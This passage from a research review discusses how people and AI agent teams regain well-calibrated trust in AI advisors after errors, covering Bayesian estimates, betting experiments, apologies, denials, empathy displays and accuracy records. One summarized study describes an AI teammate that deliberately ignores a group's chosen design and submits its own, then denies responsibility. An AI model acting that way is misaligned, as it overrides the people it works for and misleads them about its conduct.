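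After such an event, participants revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. This gap overstates any loss of reliance, because people who seldom listen to the AI are more likely both to dismiss a recommendation and to ignore the next one. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.184). Participants still moved slightly less far towards the recommendation, and this drop was statistically significant (p = 0.021).

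The same problem could affect the quiz and tournament records. Teams that distrust AI from the start might react more strongly to errors and consult it less throughout, so an analyst should compare each team with its own earlier behaviour.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* cannot establish whether the small drop was a correction, because the recommendations that seemed wrong to participants may have been right. Studies that control the AI's accuracy make this easier to judge, although they too tested individuals. People were right to rely less on an unhelpful assistant, which persuaded them in 35% of disagreements instead of 56%. But people overcorrected when one faulty aircraft gauge aid led them to depend less on seven others that were perfect.

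In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's expectations of the statistical model became more accurate, but they became less likely to choose it, even though it was the better forecaster.

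## What speeds or slows the recovery of well-calibrated trust

A team's trust in an AI agent has recovered well when it matches the agent's real accuracy, which may be lower than the team's trust before the error. Suppose a quiz team expected agent A to be right 85% of the time, then lowered that estimate to 55% after its wrong answer about Saturn. If the agent is really right 70% of the time, a rise of 15 points would make the team's trust accurate. A rise of 30 points would restore the original estimate, which was 15 points too high. An apology or a new display that raises trust therefore succeeds only if the team's trust was below the agent's accuracy. Much of the research on "trust repair" is hard to judge by this standard, because it measures how far trust rises without specifying what level would be accurate.

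### How many right answers offset one error

Guo and Yang's trust model, α/(α + β) with a weight of *w*ₛ for each success and *w*f for each failure, gives a simple estimate. To bring trust back to its earlier level *t*, successes must increase α by the same proportion as the failure increased β. That takes

(*w*f / *w*ₛ) × *t* / (1 − *t*) successes.

If failures and successes count equally, a person whose trust was 75% needs three right answers from the AI to offset one wrong answer, and a person whose trust was 90% needs nine. If failures count two and a half times as much as successes, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, these numbers rise to about 8 and 23. Slow recovery is therefore not always a sign of bias, especially when people trusted the AI highly.

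In the Bayesian model of the quiz, an agent has to give four right answers in a row to offset a first error. A typical team got only about three answers from each agent, so even members who followed Bayes' rule would often have run out of questions before their trust recovered.

The 2023 paper *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* followed individuals for much longer. A simulated AI answered 60 questions and stated its confidence each time. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only this normal behaviour, while another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more normal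 answers.

About 32 of those last 45 answers were right, but they did not restore people's trust. People who had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the other group. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence in place of the five errors. Their bets fell less, but they still earned only 4.2 cents per question.

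The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
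| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people got better at telling when the AI was right, but their bets hardly rose. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), so the evidence for a lasting loss of trust comes from runs of errors.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI because participants were betting on their own judgement, and someone could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. Some caution was also reasonable after a run of errors had shown that the AI could be confident and wrong. But a correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so a person whose judgements were right 90% of the time gave up money by betting only 5 cents. Even people who had seen no confident errors bet well below the maximum.

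Ratings can recover much faster. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, analysed responses from 198 people who each watched videos of an animated agent identifying animals in pictures. The agent got three right, three wrong, three right, three wrong and three right. After each set of three, people rated how well 11 words, such as "reliable", described it, for a total between 11 and 77. For a version of the agent that showed no empathy, the average total started at 57.7 and fell to 21.9 and 25.2 after the wrong answers, but three right answers brought it back to at least its initial level both times (61.0 and 57.9).

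That recovery is too fast if the agent's accuracy was constant. A viewer who at first considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely should expect 80% accuracy after three right answers, then 50% after three wrong ones, and only 64% after three more right ones. The viewers had nothing at stake and may have rated only the set they had just watched. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, trust in the unhelpful assistant had a similar unearned rebound on the final trial.

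### Errors in a row and errors spread out

The spacing of several errors, like the timing of a single error, affects how low a Bayesian's estimate falls along the way but not its final value. A team member's estimate drops to 62.5% if a quiz agent gets its first two answers wrong, but never below 66.7% if three right answers separate the two errors.

This difference can change what a team does. Under the quiz's scoring rules, a team whose own best answer has a 45% chance of being right should ask an agent only if it expects the agent to be right more than 65% of the time. The team would stop asking after two errors in a row but continue if the errors were spread out. Because of the hot-stove effect, a cluster of errors can do lasting harm even if the team interprets evidence without bias.

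A run of errors may also mean that something has broken, in which case a team would be right to wait for evidence that someone has fixed it.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) compared clustered and spread-out errors, but in a team made up entirely of AI agents. In a simulated escape room, four agents had to find a four-part password. Each knew one part and could pay a coin to check another part. An agent that volunteered a wrong password died in the game, and if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated one agent at random. Three agents ran on the same language model, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule. Chen measured trust by how much less the agents checked than a version of the same model with no memory of earlier games.

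When the scripted partner was always right, the four strongest of the six models tested made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. When the partner failed only in the first of 11 games, Opus made 2.1 checks per game over the ten reliable games that followed, so it regained only part of the trust it gave a partner that was always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8 checks, about as many as its version without memory. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.2 checks per game whether or not the partner had failed in the first game.

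Chen also varied the timing of two failures. The table covers only games in which the partner was right. An agent that spread its checks evenly over the four parts would direct 25% of them at the partner's part.

| Partner's two failures | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share aimed at partner | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share aimed at partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
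| Games 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |

Chen concludes that clustered failures cause more lasting suspicion. After failures in games 1 and 2, both models aimed more than half of their checks at the partner, which fits that conclusion. But they made about as many total checks as when the failures were spread out, so this cluster mainly changed whom they checked. After failures in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at the partner than after spread-out failures, perhaps because three reliable games came first. With only ten runs per schedule, the evidence is limited even for AI agents, and people may react differently.

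Never regaining trust also did harm in the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 5.6 times per game across the schedules with failures, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Designers can also program an agent to respond to its own mistake. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a delivery robot. In a short explanation, the robot said, "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." In a longer one, it blamed a smudged camera and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. Other messages were an apology combined with a promise, and a denial. If the longer explanation is true, it gives people a reason to expect fewer mistakes. An apology or promise expresses an intention to do better, while a denial is meant to persuade people that the failure should not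 count against the robot.

*Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release, describes how Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four strategies. They had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then responded with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. After three mistakes, none had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds that this applied to ratings of both the robot's ability and its integrity.

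Messages that fully restored trust after three mistakes might have made calibration worse, because the mistakes are evidence that the robot is less reliable than people thought. The incomplete recovery may therefore not be a problem, although Esterwood sees a need for more effective repair strategies. Judging this would require comparing people's trust with how often the robot succeeded. The reported results are individuals' ratings, so they do not show whether any message improved people's decisions.

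The doctoral dissertation *Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) tested apologies and denials by an AI teammate. In its first study, 109 people read about a student project in which the AI submitted its own design instead of the one the group had chosen. In some versions, the AI lacked the skill to build the group's design, and in others it ignored the group's choice on purpose. It then either apologised or denied responsibility. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the AI fell from 5.3 to 3.6 after the incident and rose to 3.8 after the response. Every participant read an apology or a denial, with no comparison group, so the small rise may have had another cause.

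Harris expected the cause of the problem to seem more lasting after a denial than after an apology, and reports that it did. But the average scores for how lasting it seemed were 3.69 after a denial and 4.02 after an apology, which appears to be the opposite result, so this part of the study is hard to interpret.

In the second study, eight real teams, with 21 people in total, worked on survival exercises with an AI teammate that a person secretly controlled. Average trust in the AI was 3.69 after an apology and 3.62 after a denial, and average trust in the team was 5.21 and 5.24, respectively. Harris calls the findings inconclusive because the sample was so small. The study measured members' ratings, but not whether the teams used the AI's later suggestions well.

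### Expressions of empathy

Tsumura and Yamada also tested whether expressed empathy makes trust steadier. Half of their viewers saw a version of the agent that gestured and commented on its own performance after each success or failure. After the two sets of wrong answers, this version's average trust scores were 26.9 and 30.5, about 5 points higher than the scores of the version without empathy. After the two later sets of right answers, its scores were about 4 points lower than the other version's.

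Tsumura and Yamada interpret the smaller swings as more appropriate trust. This is plausible if an agent's accuracy is constant, because three answers should not change people's opinion of it so much. But gestures do not show how accurate an agent is. If its accuracy had fallen sharply, the same gestures could have kept trust too high. Participants rated the agent individually and made no decisions with its help, so the experiment does not show whether empathy would help a team use advice better.

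### Trust that an agent has not earned

An apology or a show of empathy can restore trust that an unreliable agent does not deserve. An agent that is right 60% of the time can apologise as convincingly as one that is right 90% of the time. If both apologise after every error, the apology does not help a team tell which kind it has.

Designers can avoid this problem by giving the team evidence of accuracy. For example, the quiz platform could have every agent answer every question and, after each team submits its own answer, show how often each agent has been right so far. The table compares this approach with an apology, using two agents that both got their first answer wrong. It assumes that an apology raises the team's estimate of an agent's accuracy by 5 points, that team members update by Bayes' rule, and that one agent gets 18 of the next 20 questions right while the other gets 12.

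| Team's estimate of accuracy | Agent that is right 90% of the time | Agent that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After the first error | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| After an apology | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| After 20 more recorded answers, without an apology | 82.6% | 61.1% |

The apology makes a team's trust in the better agent more accurate but its trust in the worse agent less accurate. The record makes trust in both agents more accurate, and it also lets a team learn, without spending points, about an agent it has stopped consulting.

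A running record of accuracy shown as a single percentage can hide that an agent is good at history but bad at astronomy, and a long record changes slowly if the agent suddenly gets worse. Neither the quiz experiment nor the trivia tournament compared teams with and without a displayed record, so they do not show how much one would improve group decisions. But recent accuracy was the best predictor of which agents the trivia teams muted, which suggests that teams would use such a record.

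Repair messages can still help when trust has fallen too far. If an apology persuades a team to ask a good agent again, the next few answers can give the team evidence that the agent is reliable, which the apology alone did not. A truthful explanation can do more, because if the team learns that someone has fixed the cause of the error, it has a reason to expect better answers.

### Showing who is more likely to be right

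Even a team with accurate trust in an agent must decide whether to follow its next answer. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue that displaying the agent's confidence, as designers often do, is not enough because people may not know how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in its answer, and a team has a 45% chance of being right on its own. A display that warns against advice below 70% confidence would push the team towards its own answer, which is less likely to be right.

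Ma and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's chance of being right as well as the AI's. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers first collected a few predictions from each participant and used them to derive rules that might describe how the participant decided. The participant could then correct those rules. For each new case, software applied the rules to similar cases with known outcomes and calculated how often the participant would have been right.

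In an experiment with 293 people working individually, researchers tested three ways of using this comparison. One displayed both the person's and the AI's likelihood of being right. The other two encouraged people to rely on the AI when it was more likely to be right and to think independently when they were more likely to be right. All three led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and they improved the accuracy of final decisions. Most ratings participants gave of the experience did not differ significantly, so a study that used only a questionnaire could have missed the benefit.

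This approach could help a team after an error without restoring general trust in agent A. Members who still doubted the agent could follow it on the questions where it was more likely to be right. But Ma and colleagues did not test recovery from an error. For a group, the software would also have to predict which answer the members would agree on, and that depends on who persuades whom.

### Answering first and appointing a dissenter

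Teams can also have people record their own answers before they see the AI's. Ma and colleagues report that in earlier research, this and similar ways of encouraging independent thinking reduced reliance on AI. That helps a team that has been accepting wrong answers too easily, but a team that already trusts the AI too little after an error could end up rejecting even more good advice. The quiz and trivia teams all answered before seeing advice, so their results can't show how groups would have done without this step.

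A team can also assign a dissenter to argue against the majority view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI dissenter in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "senior" members and one "junior" member, whose bonus depended on the seniors. The groups decided which employee to promote and which company to choose as a partner, once with the dissenter and once without it. The dissenter posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

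With the dissenter, average satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7 for the decision process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. Junior members' satisfaction with the outcome rose most, from 4.08 to 4.96. Members also felt slightly safer speaking up, but not significantly so. These results come from real groups, but they are ratings, and the tasks asked groups to weigh stable options against more ambitious ones, so higher satisfaction does not show that the groups made better choices.

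The dissenter in this experiment challenged the majority's opinion, not wrong advice from another AI. In a quiz team, a dissenter could have argued against answering Saturn. After the error, if most members wanted to stop consulting agent A, it could have argued for giving the agent another chance. Whether that helped would depend on the agent's accuracy. The dissenter would need to know how accurate the agent was to judge whether the team's loss of trust was sensible or excessive.
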